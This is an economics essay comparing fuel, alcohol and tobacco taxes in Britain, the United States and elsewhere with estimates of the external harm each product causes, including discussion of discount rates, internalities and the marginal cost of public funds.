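A gallon of gasoline releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whichever car burns it, so a fuel tax can charge for climate damage almost exactly. The other harms of driving depend mainly on miles. A pickup and a small hybrid take up similar space in a traffic jam, but the pickup burns far more fuel per mile, so its driver pays far more tax. These harms also depend on where and when people drive. A car that joins a city highway at eight in the morning delays the drivers behind it, but the same car causes no delay at midnight.

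It would be better to charge for these harms separately, with tolls that rise at rush hour and insurance priced by the mile. Few governments do this, partly because such charges are complicated to run and unpopular to introduce. Without them, a fuel tax has to cover these harms, so its rate per gallon must reflect harms that depend on the miles people drive.

### Converting miles to gallons

In *Does Britain or the United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?* (2005), Parry and Small calculated that rate for the industrial countries with the highest and lowest fuel taxes. Around 2000, Britain charged 50 pence a liter, about $2.80 a gallon, while American federal and state taxes averaged about $0.40 a gallon.

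The estimates start with the harm from driving one extra mile. Local air pollution, which mostly affects health, came to 2 cents a mile in both countries. Congestion came to 3.5 cents in the United States and 7 cents in Britain, where people live closer together. Both congestion figures are somewhat lower than the underlying studies implied, because commuters, who fill the busiest roads, respond less to fuel prices than other drivers do.

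Crashes added 3 cents a mile in the United States and 2.4 cents in Britain. These figures include harm to other people, such as pedestrians, but leave out the risks to drivers themselves, which they presumably consider before setting out. For climate damage, Parry and Small used $25 per ton of carbon, or 6 cents a gallon.

They then multiplied the cost per mile by the number of miles a car travels on a gallon. They calculated that American cars would average 22.6 miles per gallon under the best tax. At 8.5 cents a mile, burning one gallon would cause $1.92 of harm, in addition to the climate damage.

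A tax of that size would be right if people could save a gallon only by driving 22.6 fewer miles. But when fuel becomes more expensive, they also buy more efficient cars. Someone who trades in a pickup for a hybrid and drives as much as before saves fuel without relieving congestion at all. From earlier studies of drivers' responses, Parry and Small estimated that reduced driving accounts for only 40 percent of the fuel saved. Each gallon saved therefore removes about 9 miles of driving, and the harm to charge for is:

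harm per gallon = climate damage + 0.4 × miles per gallon × harm per mile

For the United States, this gives 6 + 0.4 × 22.6 × 8.5, or 83 cents. The British figure is 123 cents.

| US cents per gallon, 2000 prices | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Climate damage | 6 | 6 |
| Local air pollution | 18 | 20 |
| Congestion | 32 | 72 |
| Crashes | 27 | 25 |
| Marginal external cost | 83 | 123 |
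| Adjustment for interactions with taxes on work | 18 | 11 |
| Best fuel tax | 101 | 134 |
| Tax charged | 40 | 280 |
| Tax-to-cost ratio | 0.48 | 2.28 |

The United States taxed motor fuel at about half the harm per gallon, and Britain taxed it at more than twice the harm. The result for Britain depends heavily on the assumption that 40 percent of the fuel saved came from reduced driving. If all of it had, the harm per gallon at the fuel economy of the time would have been $3.48, and Britain's tax would have looked too low. The tax would have matched the harm if the share had been about 80 percent, but the studies that Parry and Small reviewed mostly put it between 20 and 60 percent.

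They tested their other assumptions by drawing 1,000 sets of values at random from plausible ranges. The best tax was below the actual one in only 1 percent of draws for the United States and 98 percent for Britain. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen. The range for climate damage stopped at $100 per ton of carbon, or about $27 per ton of carbon dioxide, far below EPA's later estimate of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide.

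### How much a wrong rate costs

Britain's tax was 2.1 times the best rate, but in Parry and Small's simulation it still secured about 70 percent of the available benefit. Abolishing it would have caused a loss equal to 51 percent of pretax spending on fuel, while cutting it to the best rate would have brought a gain of 23 percent. Under the straight-line formula from the first section, a tax that high would be slightly worse than none. The American tax, at two fifths of the best rate, secured about 74 percent of the available benefit in the simulation, compared with 64 percent under the formula.

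The difference arises because the demand curve is not a straight line. Untaxed fuel cost about $1 a gallon at the time, so the first dollar of tax doubled the price, but a second dollar raised it by only half. The first dollar therefore reduced fuel purchases more than the second. For fuel, at least, the straight-line formula understates what a low tax achieves and overstates the damage from a high one.

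Replacing the fuel tax with a tax on miles driven would do more good than correcting the fuel tax rate. Parry and Small calculated that the best mileage tax would be 14 cents a mile in the United States and 15.5 cents in Britain. In the United States, it would bring almost four times the gain from setting the fuel tax correctly. In Britain, even a mileage tax that raised no more money than the existing fuel tax would do more good than the best fuel tax.

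The British mileage tax would equal $3.00 a gallon, slightly more than drivers already paid. So on these estimates, Britain taxed fuel too heavily and driving slightly too lightly. The government now plans a pay-per-mile duty for 2028, but only for electric vehicles, according to Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Drivers of electric vehicles pay no fuel duty, although they also cause congestion and crashes.

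### The International Monetary Fund's estimates

Ian Parry later worked on similar estimates for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which cover 170 countries. The latest edition, *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), defines the efficient price of fuel as the cost of supplying it plus the harm it does, with the country's general consumption tax added for fuel that households buy. It attributes 32 percent of the drop in gasoline use when prices rise to reduced driving, a lower share than Parry and Small used, because higher fuel prices also push people toward electric cars.

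Their estimates of harm are nevertheless much higher. In both Britain and the United States, congestion alone justifies a tax of more than 65 cents a liter. Climate damage adds about 20 cents. Together these come to at least $3.22 a gallon, before counting crashes or local pollution.

British fuel duty is 52.95 pence a liter, according to PistonHeads' *Government extends 5p fuel duty freeze* (2026). That is about 72 cents at the May 2026 exchange rate of $1.36 to the pound, so Britain's ratio is below 0.85. American drivers pay 18.4 cents a gallon in federal tax, plus state taxes that range from 15 to about 60 cents, according to CBS News' *Trump wants to suspend the federal gas tax*. The American ratio is therefore at most 0.10 in the lowest-tax states and 0.24 in the highest-tax states. Black and colleagues found gasoline underpriced in every country they compared.

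Congestion explains most of the difference from the 2005 results. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 2000, so Parry and Small's American congestion figure would now be about 17 cents a liter, barely a quarter of the IMF's. Black and colleagues measured average delays from traffic speeds in 400 cities and extrapolated to the rest of the world. To estimate how much an extra car delays other people, they multiplied the average delay by four, which they describe as a standard assumption. If the multiple were two, the congestion figure would halve. Britain's duty might then cover the harm at the IMF's carbon value, but American taxes would still be far too low.

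The IMF's figure for climate damage, however, is low. The IMF values a ton of carbon dioxide at about $85, the price needed to limit warming to 2°C, not an estimate of damage. The previous section's central estimate of damage, $260 a ton, is about three times as high.

The IMF reports these gaps as subsidies. Explicit subsidies, where fuel sells for less than it costs to supply, totaled $725 billion worldwide in 2024. Implicit subsidies are mainly harm that the price leaves out, plus some forgone consumption tax. They totaled $6.7 trillion, and this is the figure people complain about.

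The objection is that a subsidy normally means money that a government pays out or gives up. By the IMF's definition, British drivers receive a subsidy even though they pay 53 pence of duty on every liter. Most of the $6.7 trillion is damage to health, the climate and other people's time. That damage never passes through a budget, so governments could not redirect it to other spending, as the word "subsidy" suggests they could.

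Raising all fossil fuel prices to the efficient level would bring in less revenue than the subsidy total, because people would burn less fuel. Black and colleagues put the revenue gain in 2035 at 3.3 percent of world output, under half of the subsidies they project for that year. For comparison, the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high* (2025) puts the cost of government support measures at $916 billion in 2024.

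Black and colleagues accept that the word "subsidy" is optional and suggest "underpriced environmental costs" as an alternative. The alternative is better because it describes the same gap without implying that governments are paying out the money.

### How inflation erodes a fixed rate

Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, when a major effort by the Clinton administration won an increase of only about 4 cents a gallon. The rate has been 18.4 cents ever since. Consumer prices are now about 2.3 times their 1993 level, so inflation has cut the tax's real value by more than half, to 8 cents in 1993 money. The tax would have to be about 42 cents today to have kept its value.

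Better fuel economy widens the shortfall. In Parry and Small's formula, a car that travels 25 miles on a gallon instead of 20 causes a quarter more in congestion, crash and pollution costs per gallon, so the right tax per gallon rises. At the existing tax rate, though, its owner pays a fifth less tax per mile.

The federal tax no longer covers even the road and public transit spending it is meant to fund. Its revenue goes to the Highway Trust Fund. Congress has had to add $275 billion to the fund from general revenue since 2008, according to IBTimes UK's *Gas Price Relief?*, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to run out of money by 2028 without reform.

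British fuel duty has lost value faster. It was 57.95 pence a liter in 2011, and chancellors have since canceled every planned increase. In 2022, Rishi Sunak made a temporary cut of 5 pence, which later governments have kept. In October 2026, John Healey froze the duty for the fifteenth year in a row (Lyon 2026, *Budget 2026*).

British consumer prices have risen by roughly 55 percent since 2011, so the duty would need to be about 90 pence to match its 2011 value. At 52.95 pence, it has fallen by about 41 percent in real terms. The 5 pence cut accounts for about a seventh of the 37 pence shortfall, and inflation accounts for the rest. The retail price index, the older measure that the Treasury uses for fuel duty, has risen by roughly 80 percent, so by that measure the duty would need to be about £1.04.

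The UK government still plans to reverse the 5 pence cut in fuel duty and resume increases in line with inflation after June 2027, according to Oil Review's *Велика Британія продовжила зниження паливного акцизу до липня 2027 року* (2026). It had planned to reverse the cut in January 2027. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that making the cut permanent would cost about £2.3 billion a year by 2029–30, as reported in LondonLovesBusiness' *Fuel campaigners ask 'why hasn’t Britain done more?'*.

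### Tax holidays in 2026

The war in Iran pushed up oil prices in 2026, and several governments responded by suspending fuel taxes. Canada suspended its federal fuel tax of 10 cents a liter from April to early September. Georgia suspended its state tax of 33 cents a gallon in March. In May, Indiana suspended its excise and sales taxes on fuel, which together came to almost 60 cents a gallon.

Ohio followed in the autumn by suspending its 38.5-cent tax for 90 days, according to WOWO's *Ohio Sen. Bernie Moreno Calls for Federal Gas Tax Suspension*. WHQR's *NC legislature voting to drop gas tax until Nov. 30* (2026) reported that in October North Carolina's legislature was preparing to pause the state's 41-cent tax until the end of November, with support from both parties.

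The federal tax remained in force at least into October. President Trump backed a suspension in May, but only Congress can approve one. A push by conservative House Republicans failed in September after other Republicans objected that a suspension would drain the highway fund. *GOP’s gas tax holiday push falters in House* (Acharya, Cruz and Portuondo, 2026) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that members had "about five or six different ideas" for a suspension. *Trump Says He’s Considering Gas Tax Suspension to Ease Costs* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that Trump was considering the idea again by early October. Congress has not suspended the tax since it created the fund in 1956.

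A rise in the price of oil does very little to reduce the harm from a gallon of gasoline, so it doesn't justify a lower corrective tax. Ohio's suspension cut the combined tax from about 57 cents to 18 cents a gallon, which lowered the ratio of the tax to the IMF's minimum of $3.22 from 0.18 to 0.06. A Penn Wharton study of three state tax holidays in 2022, cited by IBTimes UK, found that drivers received only 58 to 87 percent of the saving, and fuel wholesalers and distributors kept the rest.

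### Does Britain still charge more than the harm?

Parry and Small's finding that Britain taxed fuel at more than the harm it caused was correct for its time, even by later estimates of climate damage. EPA's $190 a ton is about $127 in 2000 dollars, or $1.10 a gallon. Replacing their 6 cents for climate damage with this figure raises the total harm to $2.27 a gallon, which is still less than the $2.80 that Britain charged. The $2.27 overstates the harm, because a ton emitted in 2000 did less damage than one emitted in 2020.

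The duty has since lost almost half its real value, and the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide has grown. The table uses Parry and Small's estimates for congestion, crashes and local pollution, doubled to 42 pence a liter to adjust for inflation, and adds climate damage at different carbon values.

| Carbon value, dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | Total harm, pence per liter | Ratio at 52.95 pence |
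|---|---|---|
| 13 (Parry and Small, in today's money) | 44 | 1.20 |
| 64 (US working group's figure, restored in 2021) | 53 | 1.00 |
| 160 (2023 report, 2.5 percent discount rate) | 69 | 0.77 |
| 260 (2023 report, 2 percent) | 86 | 0.62 |
| 450 (2023 report, 1.5 percent) | 118 | 0.45 |

Britain's fuel tax therefore exceeds the harm only if a ton of carbon dioxide does less than about $65 of damage, and the median published estimate is $103. Using the IMF's 32 percent for reduced driving would make these ratios somewhat higher, and using its congestion costs would make them lower. British drivers probably used to pay more than the full cost of the harm from their fuel and now pay about three fifths of it. That is still a much larger share than American drivers pay, or than carbon prices cover in most countries.

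The duty may never have been too high in congested cities. At the fuel economy of British cars in 2000, the duty of $2.80 a gallon equaled the harm from driving where congestion cost about 18 cents a mile, roughly two and a half times the national figure. Drivers in worse traffic paid less than the harm they caused, even in 2000. A driver who met no traffic caused only about 59 cents of harm per gallon and paid almost five times that amount.

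At $260 per ton of carbon dioxide, even drivers who meet no traffic pay slightly less in duty than the harm they cause. Climate damage alone comes to 44 pence a liter, and average costs for crashes and local pollution bring the total to 60 pence. In a city where congestion costs two and a half times the national average, the harm is about £1.26 a liter, and the duty covers about two fifths of it.

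## Alcohol and tobacco: how the answer depends on which harms count

In 1985, the US Office of Technology Assessment put the social cost of smoking at $2.17 a pack. Four years later, economists at RAND, a research institute, put it at 15 cents. The estimates differed mainly because the first included the harm to smokers themselves, while the second included only what smokers cost everyone else. Cigarette taxes then averaged 37 cents a pack, about a sixth of the first estimate and more than twice the second.

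The tax-to-cost ratio for alcohol and tobacco depends largely on whose losses count, because smokers do most of the damage to themselves and drinkers do much of it to themselves and their families. With carbon dioxide and motor fuel, most of the harm falls on other people, and economists argue mainly about its size.

### One method for both goods

Manning, Keeler, Newhouse and other RAND economists (1989) applied the same accounting to smoking and drinking. They compared smokers with otherwise similar people who had never smoked. For each group, they added up what members paid into shared funds and what they took out over their lifetimes. They counted medical bills as an external cost only when other people paid them, through insurance premiums or taxes.

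Smokers draw more from health insurance, sick pay and group life insurance. They also die earlier, so they pay less tax on their earnings, but they collect less in pensions and spend less time in nursing homes. In 1986 prices, the extra costs came to 43 cents a pack. Medical care accounted for 26 cents, lost taxes for 9, life insurance for 5, fires for 2 and sick leave for 1. Savings on pensions and nursing homes offset 27 cents of this, leaving a net cost of about 15 cents.

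That figure left out the deaths of other people. Adding deaths from passive smoking and cigarette fires raised the cost to 38 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smokers Pay Costs of Habit, but Drinkers Don’t, Study Finds* (1989). The 37-cent tax covered all but one cent of that.

Drinkers cost other people about 48 cents per ounce of pure alcohol but paid only 23 cents in tax, a tax-to-cost ratio of 0.48. A standard American drink contains 0.6 ounces of alcohol, so the cost was about 29 cents a drink and the tax about 14 cents. Manning's explanation for the contrast with smoking was that smoking mainly kills smokers, whereas drunk drivers also kill bystanders.

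Manning didn't conclude that cigarette taxes were therefore right, because he thought a government could reasonably raise them for other purposes, such as bringing in revenue or discouraging bad habits. RAND's *The Costs of Poor Health Habits* (1991), a book by the same group, extended the accounting to lack of exercise.

### Who bears the cost of a drink

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publicizes a much larger figure for alcohol, $249 billion for 2010, or $2.05 a drink. *2010 National and State Costs of Excessive Alcohol Consumption* produced this estimate by updating 26 kinds of cost that an earlier study had measured for 2006 to account for changes in prices and in the number of cases. The researchers thought the total was too low, partly because it left out pain and suffering, according to CDC's *Excessive alcohol use continues to be drain on American economy*.

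However, $2.05 is too high as a measure of external cost. Lost work makes up 72 percent of it, according to CDC's *Excessive Alcohol Use*, and much of that is income that drinkers themselves lose. Health care accounts for 11 percent, criminal justice for 10 percent and vehicle crashes for 5 percent. *Are Higher Alcohol Taxes Justified* objected to earlier estimates of this kind because they counted drinkers' lost wages and the lives of drunk drivers. The objection is right in principle, but some of the lost work is still an external cost, because drinkers who earn less pay less tax and the people whom drunk drivers kill would have earned wages too.

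Governments bore $100.7 billion of the total, or 83 cents a drink. The other $1.22 fell on drinkers, their families, employers and victims. The 83 cents is a cautious estimate of external cost because it leaves out all of the victims' losses. Subtracting all lost work from the total, including the victims', gives a stricter estimate of 57 cents a drink.

The federal tax is far lower than any of these figures. *Perspectives on Alcohol Taxation* (Kenkel and Manning, 1996) gives the rates as $18 for a 31-gallon barrel of beer, $1.07 for a gallon of table wine, and $13.50 for a gallon of spirits at 50% alcohol. That is about 5 cents for a beer, 4 cents for a glass of wine, and 13 cents for a shot. Congress set these rates in 1991 and has since cut them for limited quantities from each producer.

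State taxes add a few cents. The economist Jonathan Gruber put the average tax at 18 cents per ounce of alcohol, or 11 cents a drink, and compared it with external harm of 80 cents an ounce. A large bottle of vodka in New York City carries $7.97 in tax, according to *Who Pays Sin Taxes* (2021), a Wash Park Prophet blog post that quotes a study of household purchases. The bottle holds about 39 drinks, so the tax is 20 cents a drink, which is above Gruber's average.

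The table converts the costs to approximate 2026 dollars and compares them with both tax rates.

| Costs counted | Cost per drink | Ratio at 11 cents | Ratio at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the 2010 estimate | $3.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Costs to governments | $1.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Everything except lost work | $0.87 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Manning and colleagues' external cost | $0.87 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

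The last two figures match by coincidence, since they cover different costs. By either figure, alcohol taxes cover about an eighth of the costs that the average American drinker imposes on others, down from nearly half in Manning's original calculation. Inflation explains most of the fall, as it does for fuel duty. Part of the fall may not be real, because Manning's 23 cents an ounce seems to include general sales taxes. Kenkel and Manning show that the decline began much earlier, with alcohol taxes falling from an average of more than 50 percent of the pretax price in 1954 to less than 25 percent by the early 1980s.

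British drinkers pay a larger share. The Institute of Alcohol Studies, which favors higher taxes, compares £9 billion of duty in England and Wales with a government estimate of £21 billion in external costs, a ratio of 0.43. Snowdon, in *The Wages of Sin Taxes*, argues that alcohol taxes already exceed the cost to the public purse by billions of pounds. Both claims can be true because some external costs don't appear in government budgets, such as the harm to a person injured by a drunk stranger or the time a driver loses in a traffic jam. A corrective tax should include such losses, so counting only the cost to the public purse is too narrow.

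### Why the average drink is a poor guide

These ratios use the average harm per drink, but the tax should equal the harm from the drinks it prevents. Binge drinking, meaning five or more drinks on one occasion for men and four or more for women, causes 77 percent of the costs in the 2010 estimate. A glass of wine with dinner at home usually harms nobody else, but it carries the same tax as a glass of the same wine before a drive.

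Suppose the average drink does $1 of harm to others, and binge drinkers consume half of all drinks but cause 77 percent of the harm. Each of their drinks then does $1.54 of harm, and every other drink does 46 cents. A tax that can't distinguish between them should equal the average of the two, weighted by how many drinks of each kind it prevents:

best tax = (B × 1.54 + M × 0.46) / (B + M)

B is the number of binge drinks that a small tax increase prevents, and M is the number of other drinks it prevents. If both kinds fall equally, the best tax is $1. If binge drinking doesn't fall at all, the best tax is 46 cents.

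The evidence on how heavy drinkers respond to price is mixed. In one study that Kenkel and Manning review, a 1 percent rise in price reduced moderate drinking by 0.78 percent. It reduced heavy drinking by 0.52 percent among men and 1.29 percent among women. Putting those responses into the formula gives a best tax of 89 cents for men and $1.13 for women. But the heavy drinkers who knew least about the health risks, who also drank the most, showed no clear response.

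We can avoid sorting drinkers into groups by looking directly at how the harm responds to price:

marginal harm = average harm × (percentage fall in harm / percentage fall in drinking)

Survey data from 1985 suggested that a 1 percent rise in the price of alcohol reduced drunk driving by 0.74 percent among men and 0.81 percent among women. If total drinking fell by about 0.78 percent, the right tax for that harm would be almost exactly the average cost of drunk driving per drink. A later study of state records found a clear effect on traffic deaths only among people aged 18 to 20, which would suggest a lower tax.

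American alcohol taxes are below even the lowest result. If the average external cost is 87 cents and heavy drinkers ignore the price, the best tax is about 40 cents a drink. That is twice the tax on New York vodka and nearly four times the average tax.

Even the best uniform alcohol tax would be too high for moderate drinking and too low for binge drinking. Existing taxes don't target heavy drinkers well either. *Who Pays Sin Taxes*, the household study that the blog post quotes, finds that heavy purchasers don't face a much higher effective tax rate than people who buy moderate amounts of spirits. Taxes vary more with the type of drink than with how much someone drinks.

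### Should an early death count as a saving?

Cigarettes raise a different problem, because the largest item in the accounts is the money saved when smokers die before they can collect it. In *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, Viscusi (1995) updated Manning's estimates to 1993 and recalculated them at three discount rates. The table gives the results in cents per pack, each rounded separately, with savings as negative numbers.

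| Cost to other people | 0 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 72 | 55 | 51 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | 88 | 40 | 12 |
| Group life insurance | 24 | 14 | 9 |
| Sick leave and fires | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nursing homes | −60 | −23 | −8 |
| Pensions | −289 | −119 | −37 |
| Net cost | −163 | −30 | 32 |

At Viscusi's preferred discount rate of 3 percent, each pack of cigarettes saved other people 30 cents, before counting the 53 cents that smokers paid in tax. He noted that, taken at face value, this would justify subsidizing cigarettes.

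A lower discount rate makes the harm from carbon dioxide look larger, but it makes smoking look less costly to everyone else because the pension savings come late. At the 2 percent that the Environmental Protection Agency used for carbon, Viscusi's saving would be larger than 30 cents. An analyst who chose 2 percent for carbon and 5 percent for cigarettes would make both harms look larger without any new evidence about either.

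There is a good argument for counting the saving. If the tax is meant to cover the net cost to other people, it should reflect their gains as well as their losses. Smokers who die early pay less in taxes and also collect less in pensions, so it would be inconsistent to charge smokers for the lost taxes without crediting them for the pension savings.

The objection is that public agencies don't treat early deaths as a benefit elsewhere, such as when they decide how much to spend on medical research, and few people would want them to. The saving is also mostly a transfer. When a smoker dies at 64, other members of the pension fund gain the pension that the smoker lost. If smokers count as members of society, the loss and the gain cancel out. Kenneth Warner, an economist who edited the surgeon general's report on smoking, accepted the arithmetic but told the Los Angeles Times that nobody was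 suggesting it made smoking a good thing.

The saving therefore belongs in a calculation that covers only other people, but it doesn't mean that smoking benefits society. Without the pension and nursing-home savings, Viscusi's estimate of the cost at a 3 percent discount rate would be $1.12 a pack. That was more than twice the tax in 1993, so whether the tax covered the cost depends on whether the savings are counted.

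It no longer does, because legislatures have raised cigarette taxes so much. Congress increased the federal rate to $1.01 a pack in 2009. The median state tax rose from 34 cents in 2000 to $1.78 in 2021, so a smoker in a typical state pays about $2.79 a pack in combined tax. Adjusted for inflation, the $1.12 is now about $2.60. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because medical costs have risen faster than other prices.

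Viscusi's argument is weaker on passive smoking. He considered the evidence on heart disease speculative but included deaths outside the home, for which federal estimates ran from 8,760 to 17,520 a year. He then reduced their cost to account for the delay between exposure and death and the falling tar content of cigarettes. With these adjustments, the case he described as the worst came to only 41 cents a pack.

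Both adjustments are open to question. Smokers can draw harder on low-tar cigarettes, and passive smoke may not have become safer in proportion to the fall in tar. Viscusi also calculates a case with no delay between exposure and death, in which the highest estimate is about 90 cents a pack, well above the tax in 1993. That is about $2.10 in today's money, which the typical tax today would cover. Restrictions on smoking in workplaces and restaurants have also reduced exposure since 1993.

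### Harm inside the family

In *The Price of Smoking* (2004), Sloan, Ostermann and colleagues estimated that smoking costs about $40 a pack, in 2000 dollars, over the life of someone who was 24 and smoking in 2000. Smokers bore about $33 of this, their spouses and children $5.44, and the rest of society $1.44, according to Duke Today (2004).

Like Manning and Viscusi, Sloan said the cost to society was low because smokers pay into private pensions, Social Security and Medicare (the public health insurance program for older Americans) and then die before they can draw much out, which saves those programs money.

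The $1.44 may be what remains after subtracting excise tax. Donald Taylor, who worked on the book, explains in The Incidental Economist's *The cost of smoking-IV (external costs)* that the calculation used an average excise tax of 76 cents a pack. If that tax was subtracted, the full external cost was $2.20, or about $4.25 in today's money, and the typical tax would cover only two thirds of it.

The $5.44 in harm to the smoker's family is harder to classify. Viscusi left it out, as Manning had, on the theory that the head of a household makes decisions for the whole family. On this view, a father who smokes at home has already weighed the risk to his wife and children and decided that the pleasure is worth more to him than the total harm. Taxing him for the risk to them would make him count it twice.

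That is plausible for some couples, especially where both partners smoke, but much less so for a child with asthma, who has no say. *Smoking Internalities* estimates harm to infants alone at up to 70 cents a pack, compared with about 40 cents or less for the other net external costs. Many parents care about their children but still don't give this harm its full weight.

If smokers take only half of their family's losses into account, the other half belongs in the tax. In today's money, that adds about $5.25 a pack to the external cost of $2.80, for a total of about $8. New York City's combined tax was $6.86 a pack in 2021, and the state has since added a dollar, which brings it close to that total.

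### Harm to the smoker's later self

By far the largest cost of smoking is the harm to smokers' own health. Economists usually assume that people weigh their own future sensibly, and under that assumption none of this harm justifies a tax. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000) changed that assumption by giving smokers inconsistent preferences over time, while keeping a standard model in which they look ahead and know that cigarettes are addictive.

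Their later paper, *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, describes the inconsistency. People discount more steeply between today and tomorrow than between two consecutive days further in the future. A smoker may sincerely plan to quit next month because the effort and the benefit are both in the future. When next month arrives, the effort is immediate but the benefit is still distant, so the smoker puts off quitting again.

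A simplified version shows how this leads to a tax. Let H be the harm that a pack does to the smoker's later self, after ordinary discounting. At the moment of lighting a cigarette, the smoker gives all future harm an extra weight β, which is less than 1. The part of the harm that the smoker ignores is:

internality = (1 − β) × H

With H at Sloan's $33 and β at 0.97, the internality is 99 cents a pack. Even a smoker who gives the future 97 percent of its proper weight therefore ignores harm equal to about two thirds of the $1.44 that Sloan estimates a pack costs the rest of society. Using a more detailed model, Gruber and Koszegi concluded that the best tax was at least $1 a pack higher than it would be if smokers had consistent preferences.

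Viscusi's main argument against such a tax is that smokers are well informed. He calculated that smoking shortens life by an average of 10.9 years for women and 6.9 years for men, and smokers in surveys guessed that the loss was greater. This is good evidence against a tax meant to correct ignorance, but it doesn't answer Gruber and Koszegi, because a smoker can know the risk exactly and still keep postponing the attempt to quit.

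A harder problem is that the tax helps some smokers at the expense of others. A 20-year-old may welcome a high price that stops the habit from forming. A 75-year-old who has smoked for decades pays the same tax but has much less to gain from quitting. A smoker who knows the risks and doesn't want to stop only loses from the tax. Economists who favor it must decide whose preferences count, and it isn't obvious that the younger self who wants help should overrule the older one.

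The size of H is also in dispute. Using a 3 percent discount rate, Viscusi and Hersch calculated the loss from earlier death alone at $222 a pack for men and $94 for women, in 2006 dollars. At rates of 15 percent or more, the loss fell below $25. If a man ignores 1 percent of a $222 harm, the internality is $2.22. Gruber and Koszegi's $1 correction for self-harm is therefore modest, and plausible assumptions could support a much larger one.

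### The tobacco ratio under each definition

The next table shows how much the choice of harms changes the result. Costs are in approximate 2026 dollars. The first tax is the $2.79 that a smoker in a typical state pays, using the 2021 state median. The second is New York City's $7.86. The third is the British minimum duty set in October 2024, £8.93 (about $12) on a pack of 20. The British comparison is rough because it uses American costs, and the two countries pay for health care and pensions differently.

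| Harms counted | Cost per pack | Typical state | New York City | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost to strangers, Viscusi at 3 percent, without passive smoking | −$0.70 | tax exceeds cost | tax exceeds cost | tax exceeds cost |
| Net cost with fire and passive-smoking deaths, Manning and colleagues | $1.15 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 11 |
| Viscusi's costs without savings from early death | $2.60 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
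| Cost to strangers, Sloan and colleagues | $2.80 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| The same, plus Gruber and Koszegi's $1 | $4.70 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Cost to strangers and family, Sloan and colleagues | $13.30 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All harm, including the smoker's | $77 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In a state with the median tax, cigarettes are undertaxed only if the analyst counts harm to the smoker or the family. The exception is the higher reading of Sloan's estimate, which would put the ratio at about 0.66 for harm to strangers alone. Taxes in the lowest-tax states probably don't cover even the $2.80.

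Alcohol is undertaxed on much narrower definitions of harm. Even if we exclude all lost work and assume that heavy drinkers don't respond to price, the average tax is little more than a quarter of the right tax. Counting harm to drinkers or their families would widen the gap.

The last row of the tobacco table is a poor basis for a tax, because smokers take at least some of the harm to themselves into account. It is better to ask how much of that harm they would have to ignore for the existing tax to be right. Sloan's estimate of the harm, $33, is about $64 in today's money. New York's tax exceeds the cost to strangers by about $5, so it would be right if smokers ignored 8 percent of the harm to themselves. For Britain's tax, the share is about 15 percent. In a typical state, the tax doesn't exceed the cost to strangers, so it would be too low if smokers ignored any of the harm to themselves.

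### Taxes as a share of the price

The World Health Organization (WHO) avoids these calculations by judging tobacco taxes as a share of the retail price. It recommends that taxes total at least 75 percent of the retail price of cigarettes. This benchmark is meant to make cigarettes expensive enough to reduce smoking, not to match a measured external cost, so it is closer to Baumol and Oates's tax for reaching a target than to Pigou's tax.

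When tax makes up 75 percent of the retail price, it is three times the pretax price. A pack that costs $1 before tax would therefore carry a $3 tax and one that costs $6 would carry an $18 tax, though the smoke from each does about the same harm. In 2021, New York's $6.86 tax made up 53 percent of the price of a $13 pack. Raising that share to 75 percent would have required a tax of about $18. That is more than Sloan's estimate of the combined cost to strangers and family, so only harm to smokers themselves could justify a corrective tax that high.

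Excise tax is usually a small share of the price of alcohol. According to WHO's *Global report on the use of alcohol taxes, 2025* (2025), it makes up 14 percent of the price of the best-selling beer and 22.5 percent of the price of spirits in the median country. WHO's weighted averages are higher, at 21 and 28 percent. At the median share, a beer would have to sell for more than $6 before its tax reached 87 cents, the narrow estimate of external cost in the United States. External costs are lower in poorer countries, but prices are lower there too.

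At least 167 countries tax alcohol at the national level, and another 12 ban it. FORUT's *Global report on the use of alcohol taxes 2025* notes that fewer than one in four countries with per-unit taxes require regular automatic adjustments to the rate. According to WHO, alcohol has become more affordable or stayed equally affordable in most countries since 2022. *Alcohol Is Too Cheap and It's Costing Lives and Tax Revenue*, from the health organization Vital Strategies, scores countries on alcohol prices, tax shares and tax design. The global average for 2024 was 1.52 out of 5.

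At least 25 countries, mostly in Europe, charge no excise tax on wine, so their tax-to-cost ratio for wine is zero whichever harms an analyst counts.

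## How much of the shortfall sound policy would leave in place

A tax somewhat below the harm isn't always a mistake, although no measure of the harm from wine justifies leaving it untaxed. A well-meaning government could tax an activity at less than its marginal external cost because income taxes already discourage work, because other rules may already restrain the same pollution, or because some sellers already charge more than their costs. Any part of the shortfall that these reasons can't justify needs another explanation.

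### Taxes on work

Suppose workers earn 100 and pay 40 percent of it in income tax. Raising the rate by one point would collect 1 more if they kept working the same amount. But the increase cuts their take-home pay from 60 to 59, or about 1.7 percent. If people work 0.3 percent less for each 1 percent cut in pay, they work 0.5 percent less, and the government loses 0.2 of the 40 it was already collecting. It gains 0.8 while the workers lose 1, so each extra dollar of revenue costs them $1.25. Economists call this the marginal cost of public funds.

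In 1994 Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij showed how this cost affects a corrective tax. Suppose a tax of t persuades someone to buy one unit less of a polluting good. The buyer loses almost nothing, because the last unit was worth only about what it cost, tax included. Outsiders gain e, the harm avoided. The government loses t in revenue and has to raise it elsewhere, at a cost of μ per dollar. The tax is at its best level when the gain equals the cost:

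e = μ × t, so t = e / μ

If μ is 1.25, the best tax is 80 percent of the harm. *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015) gives the example of a ton of carbon dioxide that does $33 of damage. If μ is 1.3, the best tax on that ton is $25.

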